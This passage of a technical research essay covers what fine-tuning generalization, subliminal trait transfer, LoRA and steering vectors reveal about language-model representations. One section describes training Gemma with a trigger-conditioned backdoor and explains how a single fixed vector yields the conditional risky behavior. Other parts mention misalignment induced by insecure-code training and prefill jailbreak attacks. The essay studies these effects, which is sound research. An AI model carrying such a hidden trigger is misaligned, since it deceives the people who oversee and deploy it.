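In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown that transfer doesn't require the teacher and student to start from the same model. They used small open models, including versions of Pythia and OLMo that differ in their initial random weights, their pretraining data or both. For each kind of teacher-student pair, they trained many students with different settings and counted how many became more likely to name the target animal than every control student. Among those students, they measured how much more probable the animal was than in the matched control.

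| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
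| OLMo, different initial weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer is much stronger within a single model than between models. But the largest rise between Pythia models that shared neither initial weights nor data order was 61.1 points, well above the median for a model paired with itself. A single large transfer is therefore poor evidence that two models are related.

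"Starting weights" can also mean either the weights after pretraining or the random numbers with which pretraining began. The theorem concerns the weights after pretraining, just before fine-tuning. Two closed models might share these because the provider developed both from one pretrained model, or they might share only the random numbers. In Pythia, sharing only the random numbers still raised the proportion of students showing transfer from 19% to 47%. If a researcher initially gave two such models a 50% chance of sharing these numbers, finding one student above every control would raise that to about 71%. In OLMo both proportions are 37%, so the same finding would leave the probability at 50%. The strength of the inference can therefore vary considerably, though these are rough figures for small models under particular settings.

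A lack of transfer is harder still to interpret. Ministral hardly changed when trained on numbers it had generated itself, so a lack of transfer between two models doesn't mean they are unrelated. Tang and colleagues also found that swapping teacher and student can greatly change the size of the effect, and that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to pick one up develop separately during pretraining.

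Transfer also depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in three open models after training all the weights instead of using LoRA, or after using plain gradient descent instead of Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Tang and colleagues did get transfer in Pythia without LoRA or Adam, though plain gradient descent needed a much higher learning rate. OpenAI doesn't disclose these details for its fine-tuning service.

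The choice of data is another complication. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary text can carry a trait between different architectures, so only data like numbers has much chance of revealing a relationship between models. Numbers can also carry a trait in different ways. When researchers shuffled a teacher's numbers across its answers, transfer fell sharply in GPT-4.1 nano, which suggests that the order mattered. Tang and colleagues replaced each number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher began an answer with each number. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. A preference that the student can learn from frequencies alone may depend less on an exact match between the two networks, though their cross-model results don't test this directly.

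When a trained behavior spreads unexpectedly, an inference to shared weights is still easier to test than an inference to a general character. It predicts which pairs of models should show strong transfer and which should not, and the provider can check the answer in its records. However, it does not show what either model represents. The inference to a general character does concern representations, but its predictions are less specific because an inferred author, eroded training and side effects can all produce the same misaligned answer. Records of starting weights also need checking. Tang and colleagues found that a set of published Pythia models, released as having different initial weights, had not used different random seeds for them, so the team had to train new ones.

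## What generalization can reveal about representations in principle

The calculation behind subliminal learning applies to any fine-tuning job. A training step that changes a model's answer to one prompt also changes its answers to others, because they all depend on the same weights. The size of each change depends on the model's internals, so generalization carries some information about them. The same calculation also identifies internal differences that can't be detected from any of the model's answers.

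### From one training step to a similarity

Suppose a model with weights θ returns a single number f(x) for a prompt x, such as a score for how strongly it recommends a refund. Training should bring this score to a target y, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(f(x) − y)². The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the score would change if each weight increased slightly. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the weights by

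$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,(f(x)-y)\,\nabla f(x)$$

If the step is small, the score for another prompt x′ changes by about the dot product of its own gradient with Δθ:

$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\,(f(x)-y)\;\nabla f(x')\cdot\nabla f(x)$$

The factor in front is the same for every x′. If training on x moves one new prompt more than another, the dot products must differ. A dot product is large when the same weights push both scores in the same direction, and zero when the scores depend on separate weights. It is negative when raising one score lowers the other. So generalization from a single step measures how similar the gradients of two prompts are. (A language model returns a score for every token and usually trains on a different loss, but each score follows the same pattern.)

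Similar gradients mean similar representations if training changes only a last layer that multiplies fixed features φ(x) by weights w and adds up the results. The score is then w · φ(x), its gradient with respect to w is φ(x), and generalization from x to x′ measures φ(x) · φ(x′), the similarity of their features. This doesn't always hold when training changes other layers too.

When training changes a whole network, every weight matrix contributes a term. For a prompt of one token,

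$$\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x') = \sum_{l}\big(a_l(x)\cdot a_l(x')\big)\big(g_l(x)\cdot g_l(x')\big)$$

where a_l is the list of activations that enters matrix l, and g_l lists how strongly the score responds to small changes in what leaves it. A term is large only if the two prompts have similar activations at that point and the later layers use them in similar ways. Two questions about Paris might have nearly the same activations in layer 20, but if the later layers turn them into a dish for one question and a distance for the other, training on the first may barely affect the second through that layer. The researcher also sees only the sum, which would be the same if layers 5 and 20 traded contributions. Even perfectly measured generalization therefore can't locate a representation.

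### A rotation that leaves the answers unchanged

Suppose prompt P has features (1, 0) and prompt Q has features (0.8, 0.6). Only the last layer trains, and its weights start at (0, 0), so both outputs start at 0. One step on P, with a target of 1 and a learning rate of η = 0.5, changes the weights to (0.5, 0). This raises the output for P to 0.5 and the output for Q to 0.4. Q's output moves 80% as far as P's because the dot product of their features is 0.8 and the dot product of P's features with themselves is 1. A second step on P would raise the outputs to 0.75 and 0.6, which have the same ratio.

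Now rotate both feature vectors clockwise by about 37 degrees and train again.

| | Original features | Rotated features |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt P | (1, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Prompt Q | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) |
| Weights after one step on P | (0.5, 0) | (0.4, −0.3) |
| Output for P | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output for Q | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A rotation preserves every length and angle, so it preserves every dot product. The two networks will therefore give the same outputs after any number of gradient steps on any prompts. (This also holds for nonzero starting weights if they are rotated too.) But in the original network P activates one unit and Q activates two, while in the rotated network it is the other way around. Someone searching the activations for a single unit that responds to P would find it only in the original network.

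In the example, a researcher could train a fresh copy of the model on each prompt in turn, record how all the outputs changed, and work out every dot product between the prompts' feature vectors. Together these determine the feature vectors except for a rotation or reflection. For a hundred prompts about refund limits, that would be enough to tell whether their features vary along one line or across many dimensions, but not which direction in the activations the line follows.

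### Longer training, other optimizers and LoRA

Fine-tuning usually takes many steps. If the gradients stay close to their starting values throughout, kernel regression can approximate the final model, predicting the output for a new prompt from the training targets and the similarities among all the prompts. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning stays in this regime when regularization keeps the model close to the original. According to *Helpful or Harmful Data* (2024), earlier studies of language and image models found that kernel regression with the pretrained model's gradients performs about as well as fine-tuning.

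With several training examples, though, it is hard to trace a result to any one similarity. Suppose one trains the toy model until it outputs 1 for P and 0 for Q, which leaves the weights at (1, −1.33). A third prompt with the features (0, 1) then gets an output of −1.33, even though it has nothing in common with P and is similar only to Q, whose target was the same as its starting output. The large change comes from fitting P and Q together. The models that identified Paris trained on about 25,000 distances, so one can infer little from their answers about how similar a question about the city is to any single distance.

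If the weights move further, the gradients change too, and their similarity at the starting weights no longer describes the result. Generalization then depends on the whole course of training, during which the model may have built a new representation. A researcher who sees only the result can't easily tell whether fine-tuning created a representation or connected an existing one to a new name. A short fine-tuning job with a low learning rate would stay closer to the one-step calculation, but its effects might be too small to detect in the model's answers.

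The optimizer matters too. On its first step, Adam moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) therefore derives a kernel for early training with Adam that uses the signs of the gradients.

This breaks the symmetry in the rotation example. With the original features, a first Adam step of 0.5 on P still gives weights of (0.5, 0) and outputs of 0.5 and 0.4. With the rotated features, it gives weights of (0.5, −0.5) and outputs of 0.7 and 0.5. The rotation now changes the outputs because Adam's steps depend on which axes the network uses. Someone who knew the optimizer and its settings could in principle learn something about those axes from behavior alone.

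OpenAI's customers don't know which optimizer is used for fine-tuning. Plain gradient descent would also produce outputs of 0.7 and 0.5 if the dot product of P's features with themselves were 1.4 and their dot product with Q's features were 1.0. A researcher would then draw different conclusions about the features from the same outputs, depending on which optimizer they assumed.

LoRA changes what training compares. Its matrix B starts at zero, so the matrix A has no effect on the output at first, and the first step changes only B. Each adapted matrix then contributes

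$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2\big(A\,a_l(x)\cdot A\,a_l(x')\big)\big(g_l(x)\cdot g_l(x')\big)$$

LoRA compares the r numbers that remain after A compresses the activations, rather than the full activations. A usually starts with random entries, so the comparison is correct on average, up to a constant, but noisy. At rank 16, two unrelated lists of activations would typically have a similarity of about 0.25 or −0.25, where identical lists score about 1. Much of this noise should average out over many layers, but a layer without an adapter contributes nothing. This may be part of why the choice of layers mattered so much when Wang, Engels and colleagues repeated the hidden-value experiments on Gemma.

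### Rival mechanisms with the same behavior

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as propositions, which are abstract, sentence-like statements. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavior could not settle the question, because researchers can test a representation only together with the processes that use it, and a change in the processes can make up for a change in the representation.

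His proof is short. In one theory, a process E encodes a stimulus S as an internal representation, T transforms it, and D turns the outcome into a response. A rival theory uses different representations, and a function f converts each original representation into exactly one of the rival's, so that E\*(S) = f(E(S)). The rival's other processes can then be

$$T^* = f\circ T\circ f^{-1}, \qquad D^* = D\circ f^{-1}$$

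where the process on the right acts first. Each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, so D\*(T\*(E\*(S))) equals D(T(E(S))) and the two theories predict the same responses. They also go through matching steps, so they predict the same response times if each step takes equally long. The rotated network is a case of this, with the rotation as f.

Anderson applied the argument to an experiment in which people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or a mirror image. In a picture theory, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and turns the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. In a propositional theory, the mind stores a list of lines with their lengths and angles, and changes one number, the letter's angle, in equally small steps. Both theories predict that people take longer to judge a more tilted letter.

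The formula for T\* can look like a trick, since the rival theory seems to convert its list into a picture, turn the picture and convert it back. Anderson replied that the formula proves only that some suitable process exists, and that there is often a simpler one, such as changing the angle directly. He accepted that a theory could be rejected for lacking parsimony or efficiency, but concluded that only decisive physiological data could establish whether the representation was pictorial or propositional.

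The proof requires the rival's representations to preserve every distinction that the original ones make. If a model encoded a shop with a 45-day refund limit exactly as it encoded one with a 60-day limit, no later process could give the right answer for both. Behavior can therefore rule out any theory in which the model lacks the information its answers require, so Anderson's argument defeats claims about the form of representations but not claims about the information in them.

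He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate how much an experiment can establish about a network's mechanism, which here means how it computes its outputs. For a given claim, they consider every mechanism that would make it false and find the one that is hardest to tell from the true mechanism θ. The information distance is the average evidence against it per trial, when the experimenter divides the trials among the available actions as well as possible:

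$$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'\ \text{falsifies the claim}}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(P^a_\theta\,\Vert\,P^a_{\theta'}\right)$$

Here w_a is the share of trials spent on action a, P is the distribution of outcomes, and KL measures how much evidence one outcome gives, on average, for the true mechanism over the false one. An experimenter needs at least log(1/α)/D\* trials on average to be sure of eventually establishing the claim with an error probability of at most α.

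Suppose we want to show that a coin from the hidden-value experiments does not land heads with probability 0.8, and the true probability is 0.7. Each flip gives 0.028 units of evidence on average, so establishing the claim at an error level of 5% takes at least 106 flips. If the distance were zero, no number of flips would be enough, because any method that kept errors to 5% would establish the claim at most 5% of the time, even when it was true.

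He and colleagues built two small networks whose distance is exactly zero for such an experiment. One is recurrent, meaning its units feed back into each other, and the other is a chain that passes signals in one direction. Both have the same output probabilities for every input at the chosen moment of response, so no number of input-output trials at that moment could establish that the network has the feedback structure. Recording one internal unit would give odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units would give those odds after about four trials.

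He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether the number of ones so far in a sequence of zeros and ones was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find out which units represented the answer, they replaced some units' activations with those from a different sequence and checked whether the output changed to match. The smallest set for which this worked more than 90% of the time contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

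Networks that all give the right answer can still assign it different probabilities, so equal accuracy is a weaker condition than equal behavior. The 30 networks show that accuracy doesn't determine the circuit, meaning the set of units that carries the answer, but a researcher with exact output probabilities might still be able to tell their circuits apart. The pair with matching probabilities is the evidence that even exact probabilities can fail to distinguish circuits.

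Larger models give similar results. Three language models from one family recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two attention heads (parts of the network that move information between tokens) to carry the answer, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion needed three, so size didn't predict the number of heads either.

Researchers who can intervene on activations can sometimes test claims of this kind with few queries. He and colleagues needed only 120 to 200 queries in five open models to establish that removing a single direction from the activations stops a model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. The models refused 65% to 91% of 572 harmful requests before the direction was removed and at most 1.4% afterwards. Counting refusals without intervening on the activations could not have shown this effect.

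Even with full access to a network, the researcher has to make some choices. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small circuit with four inputs. It checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, then whether these two results agree. A researcher can also describe the same states with different variables, so that the circuit computes the final answer at the intermediate step and copies it to the output. Each description translates exactly into the other. Which one counts as the circuit's real computation depends on which changes to its internal states the researcher treats as basic, so a claim that a network represents some variable should specify the interventions that would test it.

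### Retraining as an experiment

Anderson's argument and He and colleagues' use of the information distance both concern systems that are probed without being retrained. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the new behavior depends partly on internals that had no effect on the old behavior. Retraining might therefore distinguish systems that queries alone cannot. This is an informal inference from the derivation above, not a published result.

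Suppose the toy model starts with zero weights, and a second model is identical except that Q has the features (0, 1) instead of (0.8, 0.6). Before training, both models output 0 for every prompt, so no query can distinguish them. After one training step on P, the first outputs 0.4 for Q and the second outputs 0. In the terms of He and colleagues, retraining adds actions to the experiment. This can't reduce the information distance, because the experimenter can ignore the new actions, and here it raises the distance above zero.

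Retraining can also reveal some of the compensation that Anderson described. Suppose another network doubles the second feature and halves that feature's weight. It gives the same answer as the original network to every query, but it learns faster from any prompt that uses the feature. If both networks start from zero weights, one training step on Q with a target of 1 would raise the original network's output for Q to 0.5 and the other network's to 1.04.

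Anderson could fairly reply that a learning rule is also a process, so a rival theory may change it. If the doubled feature's weight were updated at a quarter of the normal learning rate, the two networks would again behave alike before and after any training. What retraining can identify therefore depends on knowing how the system learns, which a closed provider doesn't disclose. Some differences would remain hidden even with a known optimizer. Swapping two units within a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network does or learns, so no fine-tuning experiment could show which of the two encodes a refund limit.

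A researcher could test the shared-cause claim by retraining one behavior and seeing whether the others change. In the invented hardware shop, one could train the model further on replies that give the limit as 60 days instead of 45, then check whether its refund program and its advice to customers change too. If they did, that would be better evidence for a common variable than the original agreement between the three answers. Binder and colleagues used the same logic when they changed GPT-4o's behavior and found that its self-predictions partly changed to match.

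A negative result would mean less, because the late layers might learn to output "60" while the variable the program depends on stayed at 45. A positive result isn't conclusive either, since two separate mechanisms can share enough weights for training on one to affect the other. Researchers could find out how reliable the test is by running it on networks with known circuits. The 30 networks of He and colleagues would be suitable, for instance to see whether those with two-unit circuits and those with three-unit circuits respond differently to retraining.

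### Training data that fit two rules

A model can pass a test without having the representation the test is meant to detect. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from animal research, in which an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a mixed one. This seems to require a concept of sameness, but some animals solved such tasks by responding to how much variety a set contained. Failure is just as ambiguous, because a system may have the right representation in one part but fail to use it in a later part.

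Before the work on closed models, researchers studied this ambiguity by deliberately fine-tuning a model on examples that fit two rules equally well, then testing it on examples where the rules disagreed. The rule the model followed showed which feature was easier for it to adopt.

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain why models often rely on poor cues even when probes can find better ones in their activations. For example, a fine-tuned model might conclude from "the lawyer followed the judge" that the judge followed the lawyer, because the two sentences contain the same words. Yet probes can identify who followed whom in such sentences with over 90% accuracy.

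They predicted that a model's choice between a reliable feature and a misleading one would depend on how easily it can extract each feature and on how many training examples count against the misleading one. They measured ease of extraction with a probing method that Voita and Titov introduced in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). The method counts the bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who has the model's representations. The message is short if a classifier learns the feature quickly and accurately.

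In one experiment, a small network sorted lists of ten numbers into two classes. The misleading feature, that the list contained a 2, was easy to detect (about 370 bits). When the reliable feature was about as easy to detect, that the list contained a 1, the network learned to rely on it even though only 0.1% of the 200,000 examples counted against the misleading feature. When the reliable feature was much harder to detect, that the first number equaled the last (about 398,000 bits), the network kept making mistakes even when a large share of the examples counted against the misleading one. The researchers also fine-tuned several language models, including BERT and GPT-2, on 20 grammar datasets and found the same relationship between how easy the features were to detect and how many such examples the model needed. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More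 Extractable Features* (2023) extended the finding to reinforcement learning.

This is some of the most direct evidence that generalization reflects how a model represents things before fine-tuning. However, Lovering and colleagues let all the weights change when they trained the classifiers that measured extraction, so their measure is closer to how fast a model learns a feature than to what a probe can read from fixed activations. The study largely links one training result to another, as the gradient calculation also predicts. Outside researchers could use a similar measure, though, because it needs no activations. A customer could train one copy of a closed model on each feature and compare how quickly the copies learn.

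*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a related study that did read activations, in image models. When several features predicted the label equally well, the trained models favored the one that had been easiest to decode linearly before training. Mehri and Schütze's result on facts about places fits this pattern, since a linear probe predicted how well new pairings generalized.

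A model may also represent a feature well and still generalize using another. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained 12 versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They fine-tuned these and the published version, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words, on 20 ambiguous tasks. In one task, every sentence in the positive class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a". The test sentences had only one of these properties, so a model's classifications showed whether it had learned the grammatical rule or the superficial one.

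The researchers first checked that the models could learn each feature when it was the only one that fit the labels. Nearly all could, except that models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned two grammatical features poorly. Yet on the ambiguous tasks, only the published RoBERTa showed a consistent preference for grammatical rules, and even it often chose superficial ones.

Adding a few examples that fit only the grammatical rule gave a finer measure of preference. The models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the grammatical rule when such examples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training data. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never switched completely. Pretraining on more data apparently taught models to prefer features that models pretrained on less data could already represent.

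A model adopting a rule that its training examples don't require is good evidence that it could already represent the rule or easily learn to. If it adopts a different rule, that is only weak evidence about whether it can represent the first. For example, training examples of insecure code fit both a malicious assistant and one that just writes bad Python. An open model that stays well behaved after this training may still represent malice, but have learned the narrower rule of writing bad code because it was easier.

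Fine-tuning can also hide a representation without removing it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) pretrained models to count one symbol, then fine-tuned them to count another on data that offered a shortcut. A probe could still recover the count of the original symbol from the activations. The paper also fine-tuned a model back to its original task, a check that can be adapted to closed models. If a lost ability returns after far fewer examples than a comparable new ability needs, the model probably kept much of what the lost ability required.

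### The same training at different checkpoints

Each of these inferences is about one set of weights, and a model's generalization can change sharply while its other abilities stay the same. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from many points in the pretraining of two open model families, OLMo3 and Apertus. In one arithmetic test, the correct answers to the examples in the prompt went 1, 2, 3, but the answer to the next question broke the pattern. OLMo3-32B answered 81% of such questions correctly after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable over the same pretraining.

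Fine-tuning results showed similar swings, depending on which checkpoint was fine-tuned. On the Functions and Locations tasks, the models' ability to name the hidden function or city rose and fell from one checkpoint to another. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more likely to choose misaligned answers and others slightly less likely.

In the one-step calculation, training on insecure code makes a misaligned answer more likely if the gradients for the code and the answer have a positive dot product, and less likely if the dot product is negative. But a change of sign could come from a change in either the activations or the way later layers use them, so it doesn't reveal what happened inside the model.

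Wen and colleagues conjecture that the representations behind this kind of generalization suddenly break and recover. They also propose that general and superficial mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of pretraining may determine which kind dominates. In that case, the representation of a malicious speaker might remain intact at a checkpoint where it has no influence, as the grammatical features did in RoBERTa. Because both model families are open, anyone can probe the activations of neighboring checkpoints to help distinguish these explanations.

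Random noise is a less likely explanation. The results are averages over four random seeds, and the swings also appeared when the researchers compared probabilities instead of counting correct answers. One more pretraining step barely changed the models' behavior on the prompting tests, even at a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

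Some of the differences are large enough to matter in practice. The researchers picked a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did poorly, then gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 29.8% for the later one. After general training with some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of attacks in which the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful reply, compared with 21% for the later one.

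This variation weakens comparisons between closed models. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 at inferring hidden values, and GPT-4.1 learned more misalignment than GPT-4o from educational examples of insecure code. Both results may depend on where the provider stopped pretraining, as well as on the model's size or design. Fine-tuning with several seeds doesn't address this, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. Still, in open models, even changing the seed can lead fine-tuning to different vectors with similar effects. To check whether the stopping point matters, customers would need neighboring checkpoints of the same model, which OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't offer.

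## What activations showed in open models trained on the same tasks

Researchers can check some inferences about closed models by training open models on the same tasks and examining what changed inside them. Wang and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 12B, using Functions, Locations and a task about risky choices. They found that fine-tuning had often added nearly the same vector to the activations of one layer, whatever the text. A fixed vector that changes a model's behavior when added to its activations is called a steering vector.

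### How LoRA can act as a fixed vector

LoRA adds the term (α/r)BAx to the output of a weight matrix. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A a single row a, so the layer computes

$$h = Wx + \alpha\,b\,(a\cdot x)$$

The product a · x is a single number, so a rank-1 adapter can only add multiples of b. If a · x were 5 for every input, the adapter would always add 5αb, and replacing it with that fixed vector would not change the model's behavior.

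It is plausible for a · x to be nearly constant, because the activations that enter a layer usually have a large part in common. If μ is their average and δ is the difference between one input and the average, then

$$a\cdot x = a\cdot\mu + a\cdot\delta$$

If a · μ is 10 and a · δ is usually between −1 and 1, the adapter usually adds b at about the same strength. Training can produce an a like this. Each example changes a in proportion to −(b · g)x, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If the output needs to change in a similar way on every example, b · g has the same sign throughout, and the changes to a add up to a weighted average of the inputs, which points largely along μ. This may well happen with a dataset in which the right answer is always the riskier option. At higher ranks the adapter adds several terms of this kind, and if each multiplier is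 nearly constant, so is the total.

Wang and colleagues used a rank-64 adapter, which can add vectors in up to 64 independent directions, so the rank alone would not explain finding a single direction. They recorded the vectors the adapter added to the activations at the last 20 tokens of one training example and the last 20 tokens of a passage about Admiral Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. They then calculated the cosine similarity for all 780 pairs of these 40 vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Its absolute value was close to 1 for almost every pair in all three tasks, so the adapter moved the activations for the naval passage along nearly the same line as those for the training example.

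Cosine similarity ignores length, and taking the absolute value hides the sign, so these figures don't show that the added vector was constant. A better test was to replace the adapter with a single vector of fixed length, extracted from the adapter's additions. On the Functions task, this vector matched the adapter in early layers, but its results varied more and it generalized worse overall. A fixed vector thus explains much, but not all, of what the adapter did.

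The researchers also trained steering vectors directly, without LoRA. For risky choices they added the vector at the last token before the answer, and for the other two tasks at the tokens of the code name. The steered models matched or outperformed the LoRA models on the broader tests, such as defining the function or naming the city. A steering vector only shifts what the later layers receive, so the original weights must multiply by 3, add 2 and write the definition in Python. Wang and colleagues therefore hypothesize that Gemma already represented these concepts and used them in many tasks, and that training found a vector that moved the activations toward the right concept.

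Errors in a study by Mehri and Schütze also fit this hypothesis. They fine-tuned models to match places with animals that stood for continents. A model might wrongly answer "zebra", which stood for Asia, when given Munich. Translated back into continents, the wrong answers were more often among the top guesses of a linear probe on the model's activations before fine-tuning than among the original model's own top answers.

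The steered Gemma models are much stronger evidence for a shared cause than a closed model's matching answers. The vector is the only difference between a steered model and the original, so it must be a cause of every new behavior. This is partly by design, because the researchers let training change only the vector. One internal variable can therefore be enough to produce the new behaviors, but ordinary fine-tuning may not work this way.

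Even a model with a single variable may not use it everywhere. In one prompting test, Wen and colleagues gave OLMo3-32B about a hundred biographical facts that matched Hitler. From 2 trillion tokens of pretraining onward, the model named Hitler about 90% of the time. But on further questions, such as who its doctor was, accuracy swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. A closed model that can name a hidden city but can't answer questions about it could still have a single variable for the city.

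GPT-3.5's behavior rules out the simplest version of the steering-vector account, in which a single vector pushes every input toward Paris. Each model that Treutlein and colleagues trained learned five coded cities and told them apart, which such a vector would have prevented. GPT-3.5 must have learned something that affects different codes differently, such as a separate vector for each, which an adapter of modest rank could add.

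### A constant vector with a conditional effect

However, a fixed vector can sometimes have different effects on different inputs. In another task, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to have a backdoor: it took risks when the prompt contained a trigger and played safe otherwise. A single vector, added at the last token whether or not the trigger was present, produced the right choice on nearly 100% of new examples, even though a backdoor seems to require an internal change that occurs only with the trigger.

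The network's attention heads may explain how. A head computes a query from the last token's activations h and a key k for each earlier token. The product of the two determines how much information the last token takes from that earlier one. Leaving out some rescaling, adding a vector v changes the product for token j by

$$k_j\cdot W_Q v$$

where W_Q is the matrix that computes queries. If this is large only for the trigger's tokens, the last token takes information from the trigger when there is one and behaves normally when there isn't. When the researchers restored the original queries in every layer, the trigger stopped working. They call their evidence preliminary, but it's enough to make one tempting inference unsafe: conditional behavior doesn't imply that training made a conditional change.

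When asked whether they had a backdoor, the fine-tuned models did worse than the original Gemma. Betley, Bao and colleagues had obtained better results on this test. Both LoRA and the steering vector failed, so the result doesn't show whether self-report of a backdoor needs something more complicated than a vector. A 12-billion-parameter model may be too small for the task, or this training method may not work for it.

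### Different vectors for the same concept

The obvious steering vector for a coded city is the model's average activations for "London" over many sentences, minus its activations for "City 12345". Adding this vector to the code's activations should make the model treat the code as London, and in early layers this works well. But the vectors that Wang and colleagues learned through training usually had very low cosine similarity to the obvious one. On the Functions task, a learned vector was no closer to the obvious vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Training again with a different random seed also gave a vector with low similarity to the first.

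This weakens claims about what form a closed model's learned representations take and where in the model they are. Even if OpenAI disclosed that fine-tuning had added a steering vector at layer 15, researchers couldn't work out the vector from the model's behavior, and they might not find it by repeating the training on an open copy.

The rotation argument concerned two networks with different internals and the same behavior. Here a single network responds in the same way to two different vectors, which is easy to arrange. If the later layers respond only to the sum of two activations, adding (2, 0) has the same effect as adding (0, 2), although the two vectors are perpendicular. More generally, if J is the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in a layer's activations, then

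$$J(v+v_0) = Jv \quad\text{whenever}\quad Jv_0 = 0$$

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses this argument to conclude that behavior can't single out one steering vector. The equation is an approximation for small vectors. J differs from prompt to prompt, so a vector v₀ that has no effect on one prompt may affect another, and testing more prompts should narrow the possibilities.

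The experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They compared vectors extracted by two methods for traits such as politeness and formality in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the scores of the resulting texts differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. Two vectors that hardly changed the text would also give similar scores, whatever their directions. This is a particular concern for the two sentiment vectors with a similarity of −0.54, which point in partly opposite directions but supposedly have the same effect.

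*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) also reports two kinds of steering vector that were almost perpendicular, with average similarities between −0.03 and −0.05. It concludes more cautiously that a privileged direction may still exist but a steering vector doesn't have to reach it. The same could be true of the seeds in Gemma. If every learned vector consisted of a shared useful part of length 1 and a part of length 3 that has no effect and is unrelated from seed to seed, the similarity between two vectors would be only about 0.1. Averaging the vectors from 25 seeds would test this, because it would keep the useful part and shrink the other to a length of about 0.6. If the average steers well and is closer to the obvious vector than the individual vectors were, the seeds do share a direction.

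### Self-report from a single vector

A very small change to a model can also produce self-reports. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained open models on risky choices, insecure code and a game in which the model tries to make the user say a particular word. They compared rank-32 LoRA on all layers with a rank-1 adapter on one matrix in one layer, then replaced the rank-1 adapter with a directly trained steering vector. The table gives the share of answers in which the model described its behavior correctly.

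| Task and model | Rank 32, all layers | Rank 1, one layer | Trained steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices, Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Word game ("ring"), Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Word game ("spring"), Gemma 2 27B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

A rank-1 adapter can only add multiples of one vector, so the direction is constant by construction. The new result is that the amount added can also be constant, and that this holds for code and the word game as well as risky choices. It confirms that a model can learn a behavior and an accurate description of it from the same small change. If GPT-4o calls itself risk-seeking after training on risky choices, the cause could be a similarly simple internal change.

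Whether such a model is introspecting is a separate question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes Wang and colleagues' result on risky choices as a sign that self-reports come at least partly from an introspective mechanism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests a link to the mechanism models use to detect vectors that researchers inject into their activations.

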